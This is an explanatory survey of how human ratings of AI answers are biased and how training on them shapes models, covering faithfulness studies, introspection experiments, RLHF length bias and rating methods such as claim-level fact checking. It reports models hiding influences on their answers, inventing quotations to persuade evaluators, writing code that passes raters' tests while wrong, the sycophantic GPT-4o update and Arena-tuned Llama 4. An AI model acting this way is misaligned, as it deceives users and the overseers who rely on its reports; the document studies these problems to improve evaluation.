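A more faithful account would be "I estimated that the total was about 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5." Many raters would probably find this sloppy, or wonder why anyone would add that way. The carrying method is more familiar and gives a specific number at each step, and people take that kind of detail as a sign of knowledge. Anthropic didn't ask anyone to rate the two accounts, so the claim that raters would prefer the wrong one is an inference from experiments on other kinds of text.

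Raters aren't always wrong to prefer the explanation that describes carrying the 1. A child who asks "How did you get that?" probably wants a method to copy, and carrying the 1 is the better one to teach. The same explanation can deserve a high mark for teaching and a low one for faithfulness, so a single score for "quality of explanation" mixes the two.

Models can describe their reasoning faithfully, but they don't always. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64 that matched its written reasoning. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead there. Anthropic warns that unfaithful reasoning like this can be very convincing.

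The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model could have done a calculation that the trace doesn't show. Researchers also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, which is far too slow for checking ordinary ratings.

### Influences that go unmentioned

An easier way to test a model's report of its reasoning is to add an influence to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's support for a wrong answer. Young checked both the written reasoning and the final answer in the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one.

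In 11.8% of these cases, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either text. A rater who read only the final answer would have seen no acknowledgement in more than half of them. Models acknowledged the professor's authority in both texts 58.8% of the time, but they mostly acknowledged some other kinds of hint only in the reasoning. An average is a poor guide to any one model, because the two texts diverged in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

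It can be hard to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a similar study, used two automated methods of judging, which produced faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. They may treat a remark such as "the professor suggests B" differently, since it mentions the hint without saying that the model relied on it. Human raters would also need a rule for such cases.

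*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In its examples, the hint changed the reasoning. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. In another, the model skipped options such as glaciers and grasslands on its way to the hinted answer. The written steps may have led to the answer in such cases, even though they don't show why the model took them.

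This is a good reason not to treat every unmentioned hint as proof that the whole explanation is false. But it doesn't help a rater much, because a strained step can look like an honest misunderstanding, and Park and colleagues found that readers often overlook missing steps.

### Can a model predict what it will do?

Reports about behaviour are easier to check, because researchers can run the model and compare what it does with what it said. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests models with nine types of question, such as how likely a model is to answer correctly, or whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. It found that current models can predict their own behaviour to some extent, but far from perfectly.

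In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple maths problem correctly, answering 623. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement into the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. But when the researchers showed each model the change and asked whether it would affect the answer, both predicted that it wouldn't.

High scores on such questions can be misleading. If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the particular case. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only the overall pattern of the model's behaviour:

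skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

The model that always predicts "no change" has an accuracy of 0.95 and a skill of 0. A rater who saw it get 19 of 20 predictions right would probably think it was good at predicting its own behavior.

A wrong prediction can also come with a good argument. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use any of a list of built-in functions in a short program that measures how deeply brackets are nested. It estimated 0.92, explaining that most programmers would use max() rather than compare the values by hand. It used a listed function in one of five attempts, a rate of 0.20. The scoring rule gives this prediction 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

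Five attempts give only a rough rate, and Zeng and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a failure. But it shows why expertise may not protect a rater. A programmer would know that max() is the usual choice and might find the prediction more convincing as a result. The argument was based on what programmers usually do, but the model did something else. Similarly, the students' reasons for naming Tide were sensible but didn't explain the effect of the word pairs.

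Zeng and colleagues used further training to improve models' predictions of their own behavior, but their results suggest that the models didn't gain special access to their own decision processes. The models may have learned to predict themselves as a well-informed outsider would. That is enough for a rater who only wants to know what a model will do, but not for someone who wants to rely on the model's account of its own reasoning.

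### Real detections and invented details

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have any such access by changing their internal states. He first gave a model a request about some word and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern representing that word's concept. Finally, he added the pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

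Claude Opus 4.1, since superseded, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. The ordinary versions of the models tested never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. A claim to have noticed something was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence that there had been none. If half of all trials included an injection and every failure were a denial, the chance of an injection after a denial would still be 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%.

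Even the successful reports included details the experiment couldn't confirm. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, the model associated it with loudness or shouting, and said it seemed overly intense and stood out unnaturally. The experiment confirms that the model detected the pattern and identified its general subject, but the rest may be embellishment. A rater can't tell from the wording which parts of the report are confirmed.

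The model also gave made-up reasons for answers it hadn't chosen. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally responded that the word was an accident. When the researchers had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, the model was more likely to respond that the word was intentional and to make up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Like the people in the stockings study, it explained an outcome without mentioning the outside influence that had produced it.

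Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models and found that these models, too, could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, such as "apple". Naming an object makes a report sound more precise than saying "something seems unusual", but in these cases only the vaguer report would have been accurate.

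Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what a correct detection shows. Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd, without recognising that its internal state had been changed. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its activations were left alone. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers didn't have access to the Claude models from the original experiment, which might have done better.

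Singh and colleagues also ran a test that resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. In earlier work, other researchers had given models a prompt that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as the claim that Rome is the capital of France. The models then had to predict which of three categories described the internal conflict between the two. On one version of this task, Gemma 3-27B was right 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only representations of the input words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. The classifier had an advantage because it could learn from up to 450 examples, compared with the model's 30. But if a classifier can do as well from the input alone, the model's success doesn't show that it examined its internal state.

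Some of the evidence is positive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to detect altered states with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that weren't in the training, with no false positives. This suggests that training can make models' reports about themselves much more accurate, at least when researchers know the right answer.

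### What makes a model seem conscious

Reports of feelings and experience have no such answer to train towards. Studies of how people judge these reports measure what people believe about the model (attribution), not whether those beliefs are correct.

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) showed 123 people in South Korea 99 passages by Claude 3 Opus, an older model. The participants knew an AI had written the passages, and rated each from 1 to 5 for how conscious it made the AI seem. Three researchers had scored the passages on eight features, such as empathy, fluency and knowledge. A separate regression for each participant then estimated which features influenced that person's ratings.

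The regressions were statistically significant for 82 people. The model seemed more conscious to 39 of them when it reflected on itself, and to 35 when it expressed emotions. It seemed less conscious to 39 when it displayed knowledge. The participants fell into seven groups with different patterns, and in one group fluent language made the model seem less conscious.

A general halo effect would not explain this result, because it would have made the model seem more conscious when its writing was knowledgeable and fluent. People seem instead to have had particular ideas about what a conscious being would write. This also makes the effect of narrative detail harder to predict. A passage full of facts about the brain may make a model seem more like an encyclopedia, while a detailed description of its own hesitation may make it seem conscious.

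The passages weren't matched on other features, so the regressions can't prove that self-reflection caused the higher ratings. The researchers also didn't vary whether the model's statements about itself were true, so the study can't show that people believe a detailed false self-report over a plain true one. As with the explanation of 36 + 59, that claim remains an inference from research on eyewitnesses, answers and explanations.

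After reading the passages, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the model had subjective consciousness. Of these participants, 46% chose 4 or 5 and 24% chose 1 or 2. Kang and colleagues emphasise that more than 90% chose a score above 1, but this is a less fair summary because it includes people who chose 2, which hardly expresses belief. The participants had also just read 99 passages picked for a study of consciousness, which may have influenced their ratings. Kang and colleagues cite another survey in which 67% of respondents thought ChatGPT might be conscious.

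People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, gave higher ratings (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). Experience may make people more open to the idea, or people who are already open to it may use chatbots more. One can't assume experienced users will be more sceptical of a model's claims about its feelings.

### Asking a model how it feels

An assessment of a model's welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for the model itself, may include an interview about its preferences and feelings. The transcript is the hardest kind of text to rate, because answers to such questions tend to contain the same features that make a passage seem conscious. The injection experiments give some idea of how far to trust the replies, because the researchers knew at least part of the correct answer.

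The wording of the question matters a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it answered yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 replies after an injection suggested that it had recognised what was happening. Open questions like this are natural in an interview, but here the question produced many false alarms that the more specific one avoided.

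Background material also affects how accurately a model reports on itself. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document did more than make the model agreeable, since that alone would have raised false positives much more.

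The model's usual denial was wrong in this experiment, so a flat "I have no feelings" shouldn't settle the matter in a welfare interview. But a document that argues for inner states would be an obvious source of bias there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could tell a better report from a more suggestible one because they had trials without an injection, but nobody can run comparable trials in which a model is known to feel nothing.

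Training also affects the replies. Lindsey tested versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and some of them often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened, while the ordinary versions almost never did. A calm denial or a moving description may reflect how the developer trained the model to talk about itself. In some successful trials, the model also described an emotional response to the injected concept, but Lindsey cautions that the experiment wasn't designed to test those claims.

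Interviewers can check some statements against behaviour. If a model reports that it dislikes a task, they can offer it a choice of tasks many times, in different words, and see whether it avoids that one. Consistent avoidance would support the report, but would not show whether the model feels anything when it does the task.

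## What happens when models are trained on biased ratings?

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them. A bias towards long answers in test ratings misleads people who read the results, while the same bias in training data may make the model write longer answers for everyone.

### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use the raters' choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single number R. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a rater will choose:

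P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give the quantity it maximises as

R − λ × D

D measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that movement. The penalty discourages strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

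In this basic version, accuracy influences training only if raters notice it and the reward model learns to predict their judgement.

### A small bias and a cheap feature

Suppose that the reward for an answer is

R = a + 0.2l

where a is accuracy and l is length, each measured in standard deviations from the original model's average. Raters who choose by this rule care mostly about accuracy. They pick an answer that is one standard deviation more accurate 73% of the time, but one that is a standard deviation longer only 55% of the time.

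The result of training also depends on how hard each feature is to change. A model can easily add another paragraph, but it can't easily learn facts it lacks. Let the penalty be ½(10a² + 0.1l²), which makes accuracy 100 times as costly to change as length. The algorithm increases each feature until a further increase would cost as much as it earns:

1 = 10a, so a = 0.1

0.2 = 0.1l, so l = 2

The answers become two standard deviations longer and only a tenth of a standard deviation more accurate. The reward rises by 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, and 80% of that comes from length. The calculation is the same if l stands for a confident tone instead of length.

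Doubling the penalty halves both changes, so length still accounts for 80% of the gain. The extra text may also contain mistakes, which would lower accuracy. If each extra standard deviation of length lowers accuracy by 0.1, the original penalty makes answers one standard deviation longer and no more accurate than before.

### How much of the improvement was length?

Using three sets of preference data and a 7-billion-parameter model that is now long out of date, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. Answers in the same group have similar lengths, so a gain within a group can't come from a large change in length.

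| Data | Source of the preferences | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated automatically | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

The 2.0% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training. With a penalty three times as large, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15.1%. The shares for the other two sets changed little, to 56.5% and 19.1%, roughly as the two-feature calculation predicts.

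The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting models beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and they may also favour long answers.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT, the researchers also picked the longest of eight answers from the original model. These picks averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptively.

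The reward model had already exaggerated the raters' preference for longer answers before this training began. WebGPT raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72. The model predicted just 61.5% of the raters' choices. Its confidence was low for most pairs, and its high-confidence predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong. The raters' other reasons were perhaps too varied or subtle for the model to learn.

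None of the corrections for length worked on every dataset. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. With the Stack data, accuracy was still 61.9%. The model trained with the Stack reward model wrote shorter answers than the original model, at 148 tokens, and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. Subtracting points for length during training failed on two of the three datasets because the reward no longer rose.

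If a correction removes the benefit of length, training may instead increase another feature that is easy to add, such as confidence. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, with Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. Among answers with the same quality score, crowdworkers rated Llama 2's as more assertive.

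The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Llama 2's answers also weren't always confident. When it was prompted for a sloe gin recipe with no instruction about tone, its answer included a warning that making the drink might be illegal and a recommendation to buy alternatives. Hosking and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent starting models.

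### More convincing, but no more correct

A developer can easily see when a model's answers get longer, but it is harder to notice when its wrong answers get more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for the second change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from the same models before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two rewards, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs.

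The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, people had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, so the simulation rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between an evaluator and the true answer.

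The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced native English readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

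| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

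The false positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each comparison. The 24-point rise therefore has a standard error of roughly 7 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for programs, because there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more mistakes after training, and the average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049).

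The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540). But a typical reading passage had about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which is far more than most people can read in three minutes.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. In one case, it invented a quotation full of figures about the economic benefits of free access to research. An evaluator agreed with the wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often, which weakened one of the few clues readers can use without checking facts.

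The trained programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious bugs that evaluators looked for first. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but failed the evaluator's first test. Rewarding success on simple tests had apparently trained the model to pass the tests people usually write.

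Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were responsible for the larger increase in false positives. But in the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not reward good arguments. The model's explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, which the study counted as disapproval. Poor arguments may therefore explain part of the lower false positive rate. In the programming task, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

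The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only two tasks. Evaluators might have caught more mistakes with more time, but many real ratings are at least as hurried, and raters with no passage to consult would find checking even harder.

### A reward that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found a more serious problem. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage to check answers against, their scores could only reflect whether the argument sounded right.

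During training, the model saw only the start of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, the models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

The critics then used the general reward and gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Both the reward and accuracy rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed close to 50%. When the critics shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance. The missing text therefore explains much of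 the original model's failure to improve.

But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time may still have become more convincing when it argues for wrong answers. They also define reward hacking as a rise in reward while accuracy falls, which excludes the original study's main worry, that a model could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

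The critics examined the programming task less closely. The training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said the passage was missing by design, because real raters with little time can't check a long text. They also said popular training software commonly shortens inputs, though they accepted that the largest developers may be able to avoid this.

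The first defence is only partly convincing. The paper described its training as standard and didn't mention that the reward model lacked the passage. Even a rater who skims the passage can catch some mistakes by comparing the argument with it, which this reward model couldn't do. The study is good evidence of what can happen when a reward model can't check correctness, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary RLHF on questions that raters can check.

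Raters have no way to check some answers, such as a model's description of its own feelings, which puts them in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. Training on their ratings could make these descriptions more convincing without making them more accurate, though neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics tested this.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them when it shouldn't have, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

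OpenAI combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer. It believes the changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. The relative weights matter because training acts on them strongly. In the two-feature example, increasing the bonus for l from 0.2 to 0.3 makes training move l by three standard deviations instead of two.

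The company's checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same bias in users' feedback could make the model more agreeable in training and then make the result look like an improvement in the trial.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, a decision it later called wrong. It had no test specifically for sycophancy and promised to add one. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

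This is the company's early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from those of the other changes. The feedback also came from users judging replies to their own messages. A paid rater who reads a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery, so the case is weaker evidence about RLHF with paid raters.

### A model tuned for votes

In the same month, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, by then also known as LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the experimental one's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference, and published more than 2,000 comparisons that included it. In these, the model consistently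 wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Meta had labelled the version as experimental, and the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. LMArena later tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. The gap between the two versions suggests the customisation won many votes. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from length or emojis, or whether the experimental version was less accurate.

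A developer can also tune for votes without a reward model, by testing many versions and keeping the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, so a developer who publishes only that score will seem to have made a better model. If the versions differ in style, this selection also favours whatever style voters like.

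The same paper estimates that access to even limited additional Arena data can also improve a model's results on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, by up to 112% relative to its earlier performance. It attributes such gains to overfitting to the Arena rather than to better general quality. Style control can adjust a ranking afterwards, but it doesn't change how the model has learned to write.

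## Which rating procedures reduce these biases?

Style control adjusts a ranking after people have voted, but it can't show which votes rewarded a false answer. To improve the ratings themselves, researchers have to change what raters see, what questions they answer and how much time they have. The best-studied change is to stop asking raters to judge the answer as a whole.

### One claim at a time

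Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three models for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information. To save time, they revised a draft list from a language model. Other freelancers then looked up each fact in Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. An answer's score is

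FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the answer

Splitting a response into single statements makes each claim harder to overlook. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A rater who has to call such a sentence true or false may judge it by how well it reads. With a single statement, such as that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, the rater has a specific claim to look up and very little writing style to be swayed by.

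Two freelancers independently labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of labels for the weakest model and 88% for the strongest. If those answers had the same mix of labels as the rest, the kappas are about 0.93 and 0.73, so little of this agreement was due to chance. Checking one biography of 110 to 155 words cost $4, or 10 to 16 minutes of work at the freelancers' rates. The models, which scored between 42.5% and 71.5%, are now obsolete, but most factuality scoring is still based on this procedure.

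*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating how faithful a summary is to its source, using 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Some raters scored each summary as a whole, while others marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks. On a 100-point scale, different raters' scores for the same story summary had a standard deviation of 18.5 with whole-summary scoring and 6.8 with clause marking. For summaries of biomedical articles, the standard deviations were 11.8 and 7.3.

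Part of that gain comes from averaging, which would reduce the variation even in careless marks. Suppose that a rater has an 80% chance of approving each of 20 clauses, independently. One mark then has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, while the average of 20 marks has a standard deviation of 40 / √20, or about 9. The whole-summary scores for stories also came from a different group of raters in an earlier study. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so the experiment is better evidence of a gain in reliability than in validity.

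There is also some evidence on validity. The researchers inserted wrong names and negations into 50 clauses and mixed these with 50 unaltered ones. Raters classified 93% of the 100 clauses correctly, but they could check them against the full story, and whole-summary scoring was not tested on the same errors.

Raters can save effort by checking only some of the clauses. Scores based on a random half put summaries in much the same order as a full check did (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but the spread between raters grew by 30–40%. The half has to be random because Min and colleagues found that facts were less accurate the later they came in an answer, so a rater who checks from the top and stops halfway will miss more than half of the errors.

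Language models now usually split answers into claims, and often check the claims too. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misreported the answer, and 13 made no sense out of context. People sometimes disagree about how good a split is. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three specialists judged splits without knowing which program had produced each one. All three agreed on 74% to 93% of judgements, depending on the criterion.

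### What splitting loses

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the same text can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims. Suppose an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, for a score of 80%. If a program splits each true claim in two, the score rises to 16/18, or 89%. *MedScore* (2025) notes that repeated claims distort scores in a similar way.

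Claim splitting can therefore reward narrative detail. If the model adds ten easy, true particulars to the original answer, the score rises from 8/10 to 18/20, or 90%, with both errors still there. The formula gives every fact equal weight, so an error that could be dangerous, such as a wrong dose, counts the same as any other. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can also raise its score by saying very little. Evaluators should therefore report the number and seriousness of the false claims alongside the percentage.

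Splitting an answer into separate claims works poorly for some sentences. *MedScore* gives the example of advice such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain", which is hard to check because medical sources don't phrase things that way. It also lists dropped conditions as a splitting error. "Take ibuprofen unless you have kidney disease" could be harmful without its second half. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, leaves out opinions and suggestions, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025). That makes the remaining claims easier to check, but it may remove the part of a medical answer that the patient will act on.

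A false story can also consist entirely of true claims. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a model rewrite summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a misleading order. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, she left him, and she later went out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, as if it had provoked the violence. An automated version of FActScore separated the honest summaries from the misleading ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The same language model reached 0.64 when it judged the whole text.

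These were automated judges, but a human rater who sees only a list of claims would lose the same information. That loss matters because mock jurors' verdicts changed with the order of the evidence. Someone still has to read the whole answer to check whether the order and the connections are right.

### Marking errors where they occur

Raters can leave the answer intact and highlight the words that are wrong, usually labeling each error by type and seriousness. Translation researchers have long evaluated quality this way. The highlighted words show a developer what to fix, and a second rater can check them.

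The weakness of highlighting errors is that unmarked text counts as correct, so a rater can approve a false sentence just by reading past it, whereas checking claims requires a verdict on each one. Omissions also leave nothing to highlight. Looking for errors doesn't protect raters from the influence of tone either, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive answers. Highlighting would at least have made them point to a phrase, but it is not yet known whether that helps raters of model answers find more errors.

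### Sources and time

Raters need evidence and time to check facts, and many rating tasks give them neither. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, Wikipedia passages made people more accurate, but people took more than twice as long with them as with ChatGPT's explanations.

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave ten raters with relevant training a reference answer that experts had reviewed. The raters identified the key information in the reference, looked for it in two other answers, and chose the more accurate and complete one or declared a tie. They spent about seven minutes on each comparison, and pairs of raters reached a kappa of about 0.65. Three people with doctorates later matched the resulting verdicts 83% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese. Judging by length would have matched only 43% and 53%, so the raters weren't simply picking the longer answer.

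No group worked without the reference, so the study can't show how much it helped. Raters who follow the instructions will also give no credit for a correct point that the reference lacks, and many of the English references were top-ranked forum answers.

Highlighting the relevant passages in a long source didn't make raters more accurate when Krishna and colleagues tested it with their planted errors. Accuracy was 92% with highlights and 93% without. Highlights chosen by an algorithm slowed raters down, from 41 seconds per clause to 48. Hand-picked highlights didn't raise accuracy either, though they did speed up the first few judgements, before raters knew the story. Raters also said that highlights were least useful when a summary was wrong. This makes sense, because a source contains no passage that supports an invented claim, and a rater has to search widely before concluding that there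 isn't one.

### Rubrics written for the question

A question-specific rubric lists what a good answer to a question must contain, whereas a general instruction to rate "quality" leaves each rater to decide what the word means. For a message about sudden chest pain, one item might be whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Because raters mark that item yes or no, charming prose can't easily change their rating.

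HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example in medicine. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the test, which has 5,000 health conversations and physician-written rubrics. Models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, so an average alone isn't enough. But HealthBench evaluates models and doesn't compare raters who have a rubric with raters who don't.

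Rubrics take a lot of expert time to write, and they cover only what their writers anticipated. An answer that cites a nonexistent study can still satisfy every item if no item covers invented sources. Even simple items can be unclear. Elangovan and colleagues borrow the example of asking whether there is a dog in a picture, where a rater may be unsure whether a cartoon dog or a wolf counts. They describe a remedy in which raters first flag unclear cases, then researchers settle some of these and add them to the instructions as examples.

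Changing a rubric can change how well automated judges agree with human raters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three example essays to a rubric that scores each quality separately. On one essay topic, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.36–0.50, depending on the quality, to 0.47–0.55. The same changes lowered Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on three of the five qualities. The human raters used only the original rubric, so these results don't show whether examples make people more accurate. Better evidence on that question comes from job interviews, where anchored scales were associated with higher validity.

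### Three scores from one rater

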